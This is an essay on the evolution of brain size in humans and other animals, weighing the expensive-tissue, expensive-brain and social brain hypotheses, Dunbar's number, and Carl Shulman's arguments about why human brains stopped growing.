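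Although the hypothesis was about people, nobody seems to have tested it in people until recently. Bezerra, Helle and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis’ prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling*, scanned 70 healthy young women of South Asian ancestry in London. They estimated how investment in the brain affects investment in muscle and in organs such as the liver and kidneys. The estimated effect was negative, as predicted (−0.41), but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.13 to 0.23, so the true effect could easily be zero. For fat the interval was even wider, from −2.46 to 2.28. The study also left out the gut, which moves too much to measure well in a scanner. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because poor nutrition before birth can limit the growth of other organs while sparing the brain, without any evolution.

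### The expensive-brain hypothesis

Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik, two of the three researchers behind the 100-mammal study, proposed a broader account called the *expensive-brain hypothesis*. It drops the special role of the gut, and *Elevational Variation in Organ Size and Brain–Viscera Energetic Trade-Offs*, a study of toads, treats the two hypotheses as related but distinct. An animal can pay for a larger brain by taking in more energy, or by spending less on anything else. If $\Delta$ means a change in energy per day, then

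$$\Delta E_{\text{brain}} = \Delta E_{\text{intake}} - \Delta E_{\text{upkeep}} - \Delta E_{\text{movement}} - \Delta E_{\text{growth}} - \Delta E_{\text{reproduction}}.$$

Upkeep includes the gut and the other organs, so the original hypothesis is a special case in which a smaller gut frees all the extra energy that a larger brain needs.

This equation is true of every animal by definition, so a study that finds a saving somewhere does little to confirm the hypothesis. The hypothesis becomes testable when it predicts which animals will have large brains. Animals with a poor or unreliable energy supply should have smaller brains, and fairly good evidence supports this. Heldstab and colleagues cite a comparison of 1,104 mammal species in which hibernators had smaller relative brain sizes than non-hibernators. Migratory birds have smaller brains than birds that stay put, and the farther a species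 migrates, the smaller its brain. Orangutans on Borneo, where fruit can be scarce for long periods, also have reduced brains.

Isler and van Schaik go further in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, suggesting that if nearly every primate would benefit from being cleverer, most of the variation in primates' relative brain size might come from how well each species can avoid the costs. This has not been established, but if it is true, a species' brain size is a better indicator of its energy supply than of how much use it has for intelligence.

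### Do people use more energy than other apes?

The expensive-tissue hypothesis began from the observation that people use no more energy at rest than expected for their body size. That observation now looks less certain. Aiello reported no correlation across mammals between relative brain size and relative basal metabolic rate, whereas Heldstab and colleagues cite a positive one, especially in primates.

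In 2016 researchers published direct measurements of how much energy people and the other great apes use in a day. They used a method called doubly labelled water, in which the subject drinks water made with rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. How quickly each leaves the body shows how much carbon dioxide the subject produces, and so how much energy it uses. After adjusting for body size and physical activity, the researchers found that people used about 400 kcal a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans.

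A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a person's, so it probably uses around 130 kcal a day, compared with 400 for a person's. The difference is about 270 kcal a day, and the extra energy people use would cover it with over 100 kcal left over. On these numbers, our ancestors didn't need smaller guts to fuel larger brains, although smaller guts would still have helped.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Aiello's figures. She compared people with an average mammal, and apes may use less energy than most mammals of their size. The 2016 researchers attributed much of the difference to a higher basal metabolic rate in people, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for total energy use. The basal figures for chimpanzees came mostly from young animals, those for orangutans included just one juvenile, and there were none for gorillas. The apes also lived in captivity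 and never had to find their own food.

### Fat and walking

Using more energy every day makes a food shortage more dangerous, though body fat offers some protection. Navarrete and colleagues found that across mammals, species with larger brains carry less fat. They proposed that fat and larger brains are alternative ways of surviving lean periods, because fat provides reserves to live off and intelligence helps an animal find other food.

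The pattern doesn't hold among primates, and humans don't fit it at all, since we have both large brains and a lot of fat. Heldstab and colleagues suggest that this is possible because walking on two legs takes little energy, so carrying extra weight is less of a burden for us than for a climbing ape. They also point out that fat can't protect a brain indefinitely, because the ketones made from fat can supply only about 60 to 70% of the brain's energy.

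### Slower growth and more help

Growing slowly and breeding less often are the ways to free energy for a larger brain that have the most consistent support. Heldstab and colleagues report that larger-brained mammals, birds, amphibians and fish breed later and less often than their smaller-brained relatives. Humans are an exception because, although their children grow very slowly, mothers have babies more often than other apes do. Innovations Report's *No need to shrink guts to have a larger brain* gives Isler's explanation that an ape mother gets no help, so she can raise only one infant every five to eight years, whereas human mothers share the work with others.

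Help matters so much because a young animal needs energy for its brain before that brain is good enough to find much food. Van Schaik and colleagues call this the bootstrapping problem and argue that parents solve it by supplying the energy. Evidence from birds is consistent with this. Chicks that hatch helpless and depend on their parents grow up to have larger brains for their body size than chicks that hatch well developed and feed themselves. A study of 1,176 bird species also found that species whose parents provide for their young for longer have larger adult brains.

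The same seems to apply well beyond birds. The Max Planck Institute for Animal Behavior's *Large brains require warm bodies and big offspring* (2025) describes a study that found two influences on brain size in every major group of vertebrates. Species with warmer bodies have larger brains, and so do species with larger young. Human babies fit both patterns because they are warm and large, and they are also fed for years.

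All of this evidence is correlational, and the influence could run both ways, since cleverer parents may be better at feeding their young. Isler's account of human evolution also fits poorly with the evidence on who helps. Across mammals, larger brains are associated much more clearly with care from fathers than with care from other helpers. Van Schaik and colleagues suggest that fathers are more reliable, because the number of other helpers varies so much. If our ancestors relied mainly on grandmothers and older siblings, they relied on a kind of help that hasn't usually gone with larger brains in other mammals, though human helpers may have been unusually dependable.

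### Meat and cooking

A better diet could have supplied the energy for larger brains without any change in the gut. *Effects of brain evolution on human nutrition and metabolism* (2007) reports that primates with richer diets tend to have larger relative brain sizes, and that humans are at the top end of this trend.

Meat is the usual candidate for what improved the diet. Archaeological evidence reviewed by Aiello suggests that hominins (humans and their extinct close relatives) were reaching carcasses earlier, while there was still plenty to eat, around the time *Homo ergaster* appeared. The chemical evidence is less clear, because early *Homo* fossils from Swartkrans in South Africa have a high ratio of strontium to calcium, which could come from eating either underground plant parts or animals such as hyraxes. The diet probably improved, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement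 came from meat.

Cooking would have helped as well, since it softens food and makes more of its energy available. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel argued from their feeding model that *Homo erectus* probably needed to cook. But *Homo erectus* and its larger brain appeared nearly two million years ago, and the oldest widely accepted traces of fire in a place where hominins lived, at Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa, are only about a million years old. Signs of regular fire use become common only from about 400,000 years ago. Small fires in the open leave little behind, so people may have cooked much earlier. Still, cooking fits the later growth of the brain better than the earlier growth. In Aiello's data, brain size stayed fairly level after *Homo ergaster* until about 500,000 years ago and then rose again.

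*Fermentation technology as a driver of human brain expansion* offers a way around the dating problem. Fermentation partly digests food before anyone eats it and doesn't require fire. But it leaves even less archaeological evidence than fire does, so the idea avoids the problem mostly because early fermentation is harder to date.

### Gut microbes

Gut microbes affect how much energy an animal gets from food and what its body does with it. In *The primate gut microbiota contributes to interspecific differences in host metabolism* (2024), Mallott, Amato and colleagues gave gut microbes from humans, squirrel monkeys or macaques to mice raised without any. Humans and squirrel monkeys have larger brains for their body size than macaques. Mice with microbes from the two larger-brained species produced and used more energy, while mice with macaque microbes stored more of it as fat. Amato's group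 reported in 2026 that the donor species also affected which genes were active in the mice's brains. These experiments show that the microbes caused the differences between the mice. They are much weaker evidence that the differences are related to brain size, because only one donor species had a relatively smaller brain. Macaques also differ from humans and squirrel monkeys in many other ways, so testing the link properly would require microbes from many more species.

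### What is left of the trade-off

There is good evidence that energy limits brain size, but only weak evidence that our ancestors got the energy for larger brains by evolving smaller guts. People have small guts, and this probably saved some energy. But the saving looks too small to power the whole brain, and studies of other mammals have not supported the trade-off. More food, slower growth and help with children are at least as likely to have supplied the energy.

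If human ancestors could meet the brain's energy needs in several ways, then energy didn't set a fixed limit on brain size. The limit would have changed with the food supply and with how much help mothers got. It would also have depended on how the brain was used because, as Heldstab and colleagues point out, some mental skills bring in energy and others don't. Skill at finding hidden food helps supply the energy the brain needs. Skill at dealing with other people does so only when it gets them to share their food or help with the children. Otherwise, it must bring some other benefit.

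## Did social life drive primate brain growth?

Living in a group protects primates from predators, but group members also compete for food and mates, and they depend on allies who have other friends. The *social brain hypothesis* holds that primates evolved large brains mainly to cope with one another. On this view, a larger brain can be worth the energy it uses even if it doesn't help a monkey find food, because it lets the monkey live in a large group, where a leopard is less likely to catch it.

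By the late 1980s several researchers had proposed versions of the idea that social life drove primate brain growth, but the evidence was mostly anecdotal. Robin Dunbar, a British evolutionary psychologist, then began testing it with numbers.

### Group size and the neocortex

Dunbar's *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992) compared the average group size and *neocortex ratio* of 36 primate genera (a genus is a set of closely related species, such as the macaques). The neocortex is the brain's folded outer layer, which makes up 50 to 80% of a primate's brain and carries out much of its reasoning. The neocortex ratio is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain.

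Primate genera with higher neocortex ratios lived in larger groups, and the ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in group size. The ratio was not correlated with the amount of fruit in the diet or the size of the home range. A primate group usually grows until it can split into two groups that are each large enough to survive, so the largest groups on record were probably about to split. Dunbar therefore used average group sizes.

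Dunbar's later review, *The Social Brain Hypothesis* (1998), compared nine brain measures in 24 species of monkeys, apes and humans. Only the neocortex ratio predicted group size once the other eight were held constant, and Dunbar kept using it "because it provides the best predictor". Choosing a measure this way is sensible for making predictions, but it makes the hypothesis look better than it should, because the best of nine measures usually does well partly by chance.

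### Where the number 150 comes from

Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, used the same data to predict a group size for people. If $N$ is the average group size and $C$ is the neocortex ratio, the equation is

$$\log_{10} N = 0.093 + 3.389\,\log_{10} C.$$

The human brain in these data has a volume of 1,251.8 cubic centimetres, of which 1,006.5 are neocortex. That leaves 245.3 for everything else, so $C$ is about 4.1 and

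$$\log_{10} N = 0.093 + 3.389 \times 0.6128 \approx 2.170, \qquad N \approx 148.$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 100 to 231. *Dunbar's number*, the claim that people can maintain about 150 stable relationships, is this prediction rounded up. Other measures of the brain gave predictions from 108 to 249. Humans also have a higher ratio than any other primate, so the prediction extends the line well beyond the data, as Dunbar acknowledged.

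The predicted human group size also depends on the type of regression. Dunbar used reduced major axis regression, which treats both variables as uncertain and gives a steeper line than ordinary regression. With 76% of the variation explained, the ordinary slope would be 2.96 instead of 3.389. If a typical genus in the sample has a neocortex ratio of about 2, the ordinary line predicts a group of about 109 people. Ordinary regression is the usual choice for predicting one quantity from another, so 109 is at least as defensible as 148.

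Dunbar checked the prediction against hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers, who live in groups of several sizes at once. Overnight camps averaged 38 people, clans or villages 148, and tribes 1,155. The middle figure, which comes from nine societies, matches the prediction almost perfectly, but a prediction of 40 or 1,100 would also have been close to one of the averages. Dunbar chose the middle level because it seems to be the largest group in which people know one another personally, which does make it a suitable kind of group for the comparison.

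There is also evidence from modern social networks. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* lists average sizes of 154 for Christmas card lists, 134 for the people Europeans call on their mobile phones and 250 for email contacts. If people do keep up about 150 relationships, that would remain true even if the regression on monkeys turned out to be worthless.

### Can the primate data predict any number?

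Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated the prediction with more species and with two statistical methods that use the primate family tree. These are some of the results:

| Method | Brain measure | Species | Predicted human group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Neocortex, allowing for rest of brain | 71 | 69 | 4–292 |
| Bayesian | Neocortex ratio | 71 | 109 | 5–520 |
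| Bayesian | Brain weight, allowing for body weight | 142 | 80 | 4–330 |
| Least squares | Neocortex, allowing for rest of brain | 71 | 16 | 2–128 |
| Least squares | Neocortex ratio | 71 | 42 | 5–336 |
| Least squares | Brain weight, allowing for body weight | 142 | 24 | 3–176 |

Lindenfors and colleagues consider the top row the best test of Dunbar's idea. Its interval runs from the size of a small family to that of a large village, so we can learn almost nothing from it. The Bayesian intervals allow for how far a single species can differ from the general trend, which seems right because humans are one unusual species.

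The estimates are also averages, whereas people usually quote Dunbar's number as a limit. If we took the top of each interval as the limit, it would be above 150 in five of the six rows. Lindenfors and colleagues add that other counts of human groups and networks vary widely.

Dunbar's reply, *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On*, points out that these analyses still found larger groups in species with larger brains. An interval of 2 to 520 also rules out natural human groups in the thousands. Both points are true, but neither justifies an estimate of 150.

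Dunbar's more technical objection is about what he calls grades. Apes have higher neocortex ratios than monkeys that live in groups of the same size, and monkeys have higher ratios than lemurs and their relatives. On a graph of group size against neocortex ratio, the three form roughly parallel lines, with the apes furthest to the right. A single ordinary regression through all the points is too shallow, so it predicts too small a group for humans, whose ratio is higher still.

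This is a real problem, and it could explain why some of the estimates in the table are so low, but it is hard to see how correcting for it would make the prediction precise. A separate line fitted to the apes and extended to humans would also be very uncertain, because there are only a handful of ape genera. Dunbar's original equation also put one line through all 36 genera.

### The case for diet

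Failing to predict a human group size doesn't refute the social brain hypothesis, because group size could have driven brain growth in primates even if the relationship is too loose to predict the group size of a single species. Studies that tested group size and diet together posed a more serious challenge.

*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) covers more than 140 primate species, over three times as many as earlier studies. With body size and shared ancestry controlled for, fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. Group size, social system and mating system didn't predict brain size.

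The link with fruit can be explained in two ways. Ripe fruit is scattered, available only for a short time and often inside a tough skin, so a fruit-eater may need a better memory and more skilful hands than a leaf-eater. Fruit is also richer in energy than leaves, so it may simply supply the energy a large brain needs. *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, an account of the study by its lead researcher, mentions both explanations. If fruit only supplied energy, something else must have made a larger brain useful, and that could still have been social life.

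Powell, Isler and Barton reached a similar result in 2017 using two large sets of primate data. They found links between brain size and ecological factors such as diet, but little sign of a link with group size. However, their results differed between the datasets even when they used the same species and predictors, which is a reason for caution about other studies' results as well as their own.

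Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, studied 83 primates and 85 carnivores. In primates, every best-fitting model included diet, but the size of the whole brain was also linked to two measures of social life. In carnivores, home range size mattered most and social life didn't seem to matter.

### Why the studies disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they allow for body size in different ways. Suppose a species doubles in weight over a million years while its brain stays the same size. Its relative brain size falls, although it may be no less clever than before. Body size changes more easily than brain size, so relative brain size can reflect the history of the body as much as that of the brain. Absolute brain size ignores the fact that part of any brain is used to run the body. The neocortex ratio avoids the comparison with body size, but a high ratio can come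 from a large neocortex or from a small rest of the brain.

The choice of species also matters. DeCasien began the 2017 study after noticing that one earlier paper had found the largest brains in monogamous primates, while another had found them in species where several males live with several females. The two papers used different species, and both reported their results as support for the social brain hypothesis. Measurements of the neocortex exist for far fewer species than measurements of the whole brain, whose size researchers can estimate by filling an empty skull with beads. The studies with the most species therefore tend to measure the whole brain, and when their results differ from those of neocortex studies, it is hard to tell whether the larger sample or the different measure is the reason.

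The studies also differ in which variable they predict. Dunbar usually predicts group size from brain size, while DeCasien and colleagues and Powell and colleagues predicted brain size from group size and diet together. Dunbar objects that this treats diet and group size as rival causes when diet may be a consequence of brain size. If larger groups favour larger brains, and larger brains then require richer food, diet will be closely correlated with brain size without causing its growth.

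This could mislead. For example, suppose education raises people's incomes and people with higher incomes buy more expensive cars. If we predict income from both education and the price of the car, we will attribute much of the difference in income to the car, even though buying an expensive car doesn't raise anyone's income. But in a large sample, education would still show some effect. Dunbar's objection can therefore explain why group size looks weaker alongside diet, but it less easily explains why group size has no clear effect at all.

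Dunbar also argues that group size can't determine brain size because an animal's brain finishes growing long before the animal reaches its adult group. This seems to me to confuse brain growth within one animal's lifetime with the evolution of brain size over many generations.

The regressions compare species over millions of years. Over that time, living in larger groups could favour larger brains, and Dunbar hypothesised that it did.

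### The defence of the social brain

In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) reviewed 44 analyses of primate brains to see whether the choice of brain measure could explain the conflict. The table shows how many of the analyses that tested for a link found a significant one.

| Brain measure | Social life | Diet and range | Cognitive performance |
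|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute brain size | 3 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 8 of 9 |
| Neocortex size | 4 of 6 | not tested | 8 of 8 |
| Neocortex ratio | 6 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 6 |
| Relative brain size | 7 of 15 | leaf-eating 6 of 7, fruit 1 of 2, home range 1 of 5 | 3 of 9 |

Social life is associated with the neocortex ratio, while leaf-eating is associated with a small brain relative to body size. Shultz and Dunbar conclude that the two sides of the debate have been measuring different things. The neocortex reflects the problems an animal can solve, while relative brain size reflects how much energy it can spare for its brain. This fits the evidence that energy supply limits brain growth, and it explains much of the disagreement.

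The counts are weaker evidence than they seem. Many of these analyses reused the same brain measurements, so six successes out of six are not independent confirmations. Studies that find no effect are also less likely to be published. Shultz and Dunbar mention both problems. Lindenfors and colleagues cite several studies that found no significant link between group size and the neocortex.

Shultz and Dunbar also ran a path analysis, which predicts each variable from all the others to try to work out how they are connected. Body size, group size and fruit-eating all predicted the size of the whole brain. When they separated the neocortex from the rest of the brain, group size was associated with the size of the neocortex, and fruit-eating with the size of the rest.

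Path analysis can suggest which variables are directly connected, but it is much worse at showing which way the influence runs. Suppose brain size links group size and diet. Larger groups might have favoured larger brains, which then required richer food, or richer food might have allowed larger brains, which then made larger groups possible. Both explanations predict that group size and diet will be unrelated among species with brains of the same size, so correlations across living species can't show which is right. Dunbar and Shultz acknowledge in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017) that virtually all the evidence in this field is correlational.

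### Larger groups first, richer food second

*Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (Dunbar, 2026) tries to establish the order of events by comparing pairs of related species. In each pair, Dunbar checked whether the species with the larger brain for its body size also lived in larger groups and ate more fruit. On average it did both, with correlations of 0.61 for group size and 0.42 for fruit. Dunbar concludes that predators made larger groups necessary, larger groups favoured larger brains, and brains could grow substantially only in species that switched to a richer diet.

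This account is plausible and would make both sides of the argument partly right, but the evidence for the order of events is thin. Dunbar had only about two dozen pairs. He tested six possible causal chains and found one that was significant, at $p = 0.028$, which is weak evidence for the best of six. When he compared pairs whose brains had grown more than expected with pairs whose brains had grown less, the difference in fruit-eating was significant only after he left out lemurs and their relatives, and only with a one-sided test. A two-sided test would have given a $p$ of about 0.06.

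The result also fits poorly with the 2022 review, in which relative brain size was the measure associated with diet and only sometimes with social life. In the new study, relative brain size is more strongly associated with group size than with eating fruit.

The brains of human ancestors began to grow steeply about 2.5 million years ago, as early *Homo* moved into open country with more predators and fewer trees to climb. Dunbar dates the shift towards meat to about 2 million years ago. The timing is roughly consistent with a richer diet supporting the growth, but the dates are too uncertain to show which change came first.

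### Social fish and solitary octopuses

If social life favours larger brains in general, the effect should appear in other animals. In *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes*, Ma, Bose and colleagues (2025) looked for it within a single species, which avoids many of the problems of comparing different species. *Neolamprologus brevis* is a small fish that shelters in empty snail shells on the floor of Lake Tanganyika. At one site the shells lie packed together, and each fish had about six neighbours within 50 centimetres. At another site 14 kilometres away, the shells are far apart, and a fish usually had only its mate nearby.

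Fish at the crowded site interacted about seven times as often as fish at the other site, and a fish of average weight had a 17.1% larger brain. The telencephalon, a region involved in social decisions, was larger even relative to the rest of the brain. Fish at the two sites fed at similar rates, so extra food probably doesn't explain the difference.

Ma and colleagues measured the brains of 43 fish, but the fish came from only one crowded site and one less crowded site. Predators or anything else that differed between the sites could therefore explain the difference in brain size. Fish brains also change a lot with experience, so the crowded fish may have grown larger brains during their lives rather than evolved them.

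Cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) are harder for the hypothesis to explain. They have some of the largest brains of any invertebrates, but most live alone, die after breeding once and give their young little or no care. Many eat each other. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) covers 79 species. Those that live on or near the seafloor, where food is more plentiful and varied, had larger brains for their size than those in open water. Species that live in groups had slightly smaller brains than solitary ones, although the interval for that difference included zero.

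An animal can evolve a large brain without much of a social life, but that doesn't tell us why primates evolved theirs. A squid in a shoal may not be able to tell its neighbours apart, whereas a baboon has to keep track of allies, rivals and relatives. Dunbar now claims a steady relationship between brain size and group size only for primates, and says that in most other mammals and birds, the species that form lasting pairs have the larger brains. This may well be correct, but a hypothesis that makes different predictions for different animals is harder to prove wrong.

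Results from other animal groups are mixed. Basava and colleagues cite studies in which solitary mole-rats and reptiles had larger brains than social ones. They also cite a meta-analysis that found a positive link between social life and cognitive ability across many kinds of animal.

### Did selection favour social skill in particular?

If group living did enlarge primate brains, some evidence suggests that it improved social skill in particular, though it might have made primates cleverer in general. Dunbar's 1998 review reports that primates with larger neocortices deceive one another more often, after allowing for how much researchers have studied each species. It also reports that high rank gives males less of a mating advantage in those species. This is probably because low-ranking males get around stronger rivals by forming alliances and winning over females. People use social intelligence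 in a similar way, to influence others they can't force.

Primate species that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Shultz and Dunbar recorded which of 11 behaviours occur in each of 129 species. Deception, coalitions and policing of fights tended to occur in the same species as tool use, innovation and extracting hidden food. They take this as a sign that much of primate intelligence is general. They still think social life came first, because stable groups appeared early in primate evolution, while tool use is found in only a few lineages. That is a reasonable argument about what started primate brain growth, but it doesn't show that the resulting intelligence is specifically social.

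In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues published the best-known attempt to separate the two kinds of skill in humans. They gave the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the larger of two quantities. Others were social, such as copying a solution or using someone's gaze or pointing to find food. On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right and orangutans got 59%. On the social tasks, children got about 74% right, and chimpanzees and orangutans each got about half that.

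Herrmann's group concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from other people, which then let them acquire everything else. If humans were just generally cleverer than apes, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of test.

The comparison was not entirely fair to the apes. The experimenters were human, so only the apes had to read another species. The children also had a parent with them and already knew some language. Shultz and Dunbar doubt such tests more generally, because there is little evidence that the physical tasks measure what primates need for finding food, and because many social and physical tasks depend on general abilities such as learning associations.

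*The lemur baseline* gave the same set of tests to three lemur species, whose brains are much smaller than those of monkeys and apes. The lemurs did worse on the physical tasks but about as well on the social ones, which we would not expect if larger primate brains evolved mainly for social skill.

The tasks also provide little evidence about persuasion, because a toddler who copies a solution is learning from someone rather than changing that person's mind. The experiment is decent evidence that humans are unusually good at learning from one another from an early age, but it doesn't show how strongly selection favoured the ability to influence people.

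### Being useful is not the same as being at a maximum

If the social brain hypothesis is right, primates with larger brains left more offspring because they handled their groups better. In that case, social life raised the size at which primate brains stopped evolving to be larger, but an even larger brain would still have brought some further benefit.

Dunbar's equation, taken at face value, has no maximum either. Group size rises with the neocortex ratio to the power 3.389, and the line doesn't flatten as it approaches humans. A neocortex ratio 10% higher than ours would give a group of about 204 instead of 148. The prediction for humans is too uncertain to treat 204 as a serious forecast. But anyone who cites the link between brains and groups as evidence that people are near a ceiling has to explain why the same link predicts larger groups for a larger neocortex.

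Dunbar argues that a species tends not to evolve a larger brain than it immediately needs. If a group of 50 is enough to keep leopards away, a monkey gains little from a brain that could manage a group of 80, even though such a brain is possible.

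## Why did human brains stop growing?

Human brains tripled in size over about four million years and then stopped growing. Perhaps people had little left to gain from larger brains. Or perhaps larger brains would still have helped a lot, but their drawbacks would have outweighed the benefits. Only the first explanation would put people near a limit on what intelligence can achieve.

### Two curves that stop in the same place

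Suppose that each unit of brain, $b$, costs an animal one unit of reproductive success, and consider two ways in which the benefit might rise:

$$B_1(b) = 3\ln b \qquad \text{and} \qquad B_2(b) = 20.1\,(1 - e^{-b}).$$

The first curve keeps rising, but more and more slowly. The second rises steeply and then flattens out at 20.1. Their slopes are $3/b$ and $20.1e^{-b}$, and both fall to 1, the cost of one more unit, at $b = 3$. Growth stops there in both cases, so a biologist who measured only the animals' brains could not tell the two cases apart.

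| | $3\ln b$ | $20.1(1-e^{-b})$ |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit where growth stops, at $b = 3$ | 3.3 | 19.1 |
| Benefit at $b = 30$ | 10.2 | 20.1 |
| New stopping point if the cost per unit halves | 6 | 3.7 |
| Fall in cost needed to triple the stopping point | 3-fold | about 400-fold |

With the first curve, a brain ten times as large would bring three times the benefit. Evolution would never produce it, because the animal would lose 30 units of reproductive success and gain only 10.2. With the second curve, only 5% of the possible benefit is left when growth stops.

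Both curves show benefit in offspring, not skill. A chief who already has as many allies as the camp can feed may gain no more children by winning another argument, but he could still get better at winning arguments. So if the second curve is right, better persuasion had stopped producing more children, but people may not be close to the best possible persuaders.

### What happens when energy is easier to get

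If the energy cost of brains halves, the first curve predicts that they will double in size, while the second predicts growth of only 23%. Under the second curve, brains would triple, as they did in our ancestors, only if the cost fell about 400-fold, which no change of diet could achieve.

The benefits probably changed too. Language and tools gave our ancestors more to learn and more uses for what they learned, so the whole benefit curve may have moved up. This means we can't tell from human brain growth alone which curve is right.

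Among other animals, species with a richer or steadier energy supply tend to have larger brains, which suggests that a larger brain would still have been useful when energy was scarcer. But a richer diet, such as fruit or meat, may also require more thought. If so, brains grew because the diet required more thought, and the extra energy only made the growth possible.

This objection works better for the evidence about fruit than for some of the other evidence. If difficulty in finding food were the main influence on brain size, the orangutans of Borneo, where fruit is often scarce, should have larger brains than other orangutans, but their brains are smaller. Bird species that feed their young for longer also have larger brains, even though chicks don't need intelligence to eat what their parents bring them.

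These are only correlations. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point out in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) that a brain that grew for another reason might also let a species cope with a more variable environment.

The energy evidence still seems to fit the first curve better than the second, but it covers everything a brain is useful for. The remaining benefits might have been mostly in finding food, with very little left to gain from dealing better with people.

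### Shulman's account of the costs

In his interview with Patel, Carl Shulman first explains why the benefits of a large brain rose so much in humans. He describes a self-reinforcing process in which people learned skills from one another, which made a large brain more useful, and some of those skills, such as hunting and using fire, supplied the energy to run it. Other apes can copy a skill, but they rarely teach and easily lose what they have learned. Whales have large brains but lack the hands needed for skills such as using fire.

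In a written exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, Shulman tries to put rough numbers on this. He cites claims that intelligence correlates with job success at 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors, and at about 0.2 for simple manual work. If the equivalent figure for an elephant or an orca were 0.05 or 0.1, he reckons, intelligence would bring them 4 to 10 times less reproductive benefit. The animal figures are guesses, but a smaller benefit would be one reason why a large animal that could easily feed a bigger brain might not evolve one.

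Shulman then considers how else our ancestors could have used the energy. Infectious disease killed a large share of them, so a stronger immune system might have saved more lives than a better brain. Immune responses take a lot of energy. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) report in *The Wisdom of Nature* that each degree of fever raises resting energy use by 13%, so a two-degree fever takes more extra energy than the whole brain uses. Infected children also increase their protein turnover by 70%, even when malnourished.

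A larger brain also makes famine harder to survive because it uses more energy. The whole brain accounts for 20% of the body's resting energy use, so someone with a brain a tenth smaller would save about 2%, and body fat that would otherwise last 60 days would last about one day longer. That could still matter over thousands of famines. Shulman says that someone who needed 20% less energy would be much more likely to survive a famine, but that would mean saving all the energy the brain uses, so the advantage of a somewhat smaller brain is much less than this figure suggests.

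Harmful mutations also limit brains, even when energy is plentiful. Suppose new copies of a harmful mutation arise at a rate $u$ per generation, and the mutation reduces its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction $s$. Selection removes copies as fast as new ones arise when the mutation's frequency is about $u/s$. For the same $u$, a mutation that reduces reproductive success by 0.1% will therefore be ten times as common as one that reduces it by 1%.

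Many mutations that slightly impair the brain will persist for this reason, especially if resistance to malaria or the ability to survive a famine matters more for reproduction. Shulman adds that when selection rapidly spreads a new trait, such as digesting milk, it can also spread harmful mutations nearby on the same chromosome. If he is right, everyone carries some of this damage, so the average person falls some way short of what a human brain of the present size could do.

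Early death may be the most important drawback, because it makes a long childhood so risky. If Shulman's small animal has a 50% chance of dying every three months, the fraction of young that survive a childhood of $t$ months is $2^{-t/3}$. Half survive the original childhood of 3 months, but only $2^{-10}$, or one in 1,024, survive a childhood of 30 months. Shulman calls this a 1,024-fold loss. Compared with the original childhood, the loss is 512-fold, which is still large enough to support his point.

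At these death rates, about a fifth of the young die during each extra month of childhood, so the survivors would need to have 26% more offspring to make up for it. In a species that loses 2% of its young each year, survivors need only about 2% more offspring to make up for an extra year of learning. This is why long childhoods evolve in large, long-lived animals, and why safety can favour a bigger brain as much as food does.

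AI developers don't face this problem, because the cost of training a system rises roughly in proportion to the length of training. Shulman also applies a rule that AI developers used to match a model's size to the amount of training data. By that rule, a brain as large as ours should get many millions of years of education. The figure means little, because synapses are not much like the parameters of an AI model, but a human life may well be too short to make full use of a human brain.

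### Would doubling the brain be worth it?

Shulman also estimates what a much larger brain would bring. Large studies using brain scans find a correlation of 0.25 to 0.3 between brain size and cognitive ability, and the standard deviation of brain size is about 10% of the average. Doubling the brain adds 100%, or ten standard deviations, so the predicted gain in ability is

$$10 \times 0.25 = 2.5 \quad \text{to} \quad 10 \times 0.3 = 3 \text{ standard deviations.}$$

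Shulman counts a doubling of brain size as eight standard deviations and gets an IQ gain of two standard deviations. Counting it as eight is defensible if each standard deviation multiplies brain size by 1.1, since doubling then takes 7.3 of them. The gain would then be 1.8 to 2.2 standard deviations. At 15 IQ points per standard deviation, the different versions of this estimate range from 27 to 45 points.

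Other sources give higher correlations. Bostrom and Sandberg use 0.33, and *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) raises this to 0.4. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Shulman himself gives 0.3 to 0.4 after correcting for errors in measuring ability. A correlation of 0.4 would bring the gain to as much as 60 points.

The bigger problem is that differences between people are a poor guide to what would happen if everyone's brain doubled in size. Nobody has a brain ten standard deviations above average, so the calculation extrapolates far beyond the data. The estimate may also be too high, because good childhood nutrition could explain part of the correlation by improving both brain growth and test scores.

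The estimate could just as easily be too low. People with large brains have much the same wiring and length of childhood as everyone else, whereas a lineage that evolved brains twice as large would have had many generations to reorganise them and to lengthen the time spent learning.

We can check the method by applying it to a brain the size of a chimpanzee's, which is about a third the size of ours. It predicts that a person with a brain that small would score 1.7 to 3.5 standard deviations below average, depending on how we count. Most people who score in that range can talk, and no chimpanzee can. Some of the difference between the species must come from wiring rather than size, so this doesn't tell us what doubling a human brain would do. But it does show that variation among people leaves out much of what matters when brains evolve.

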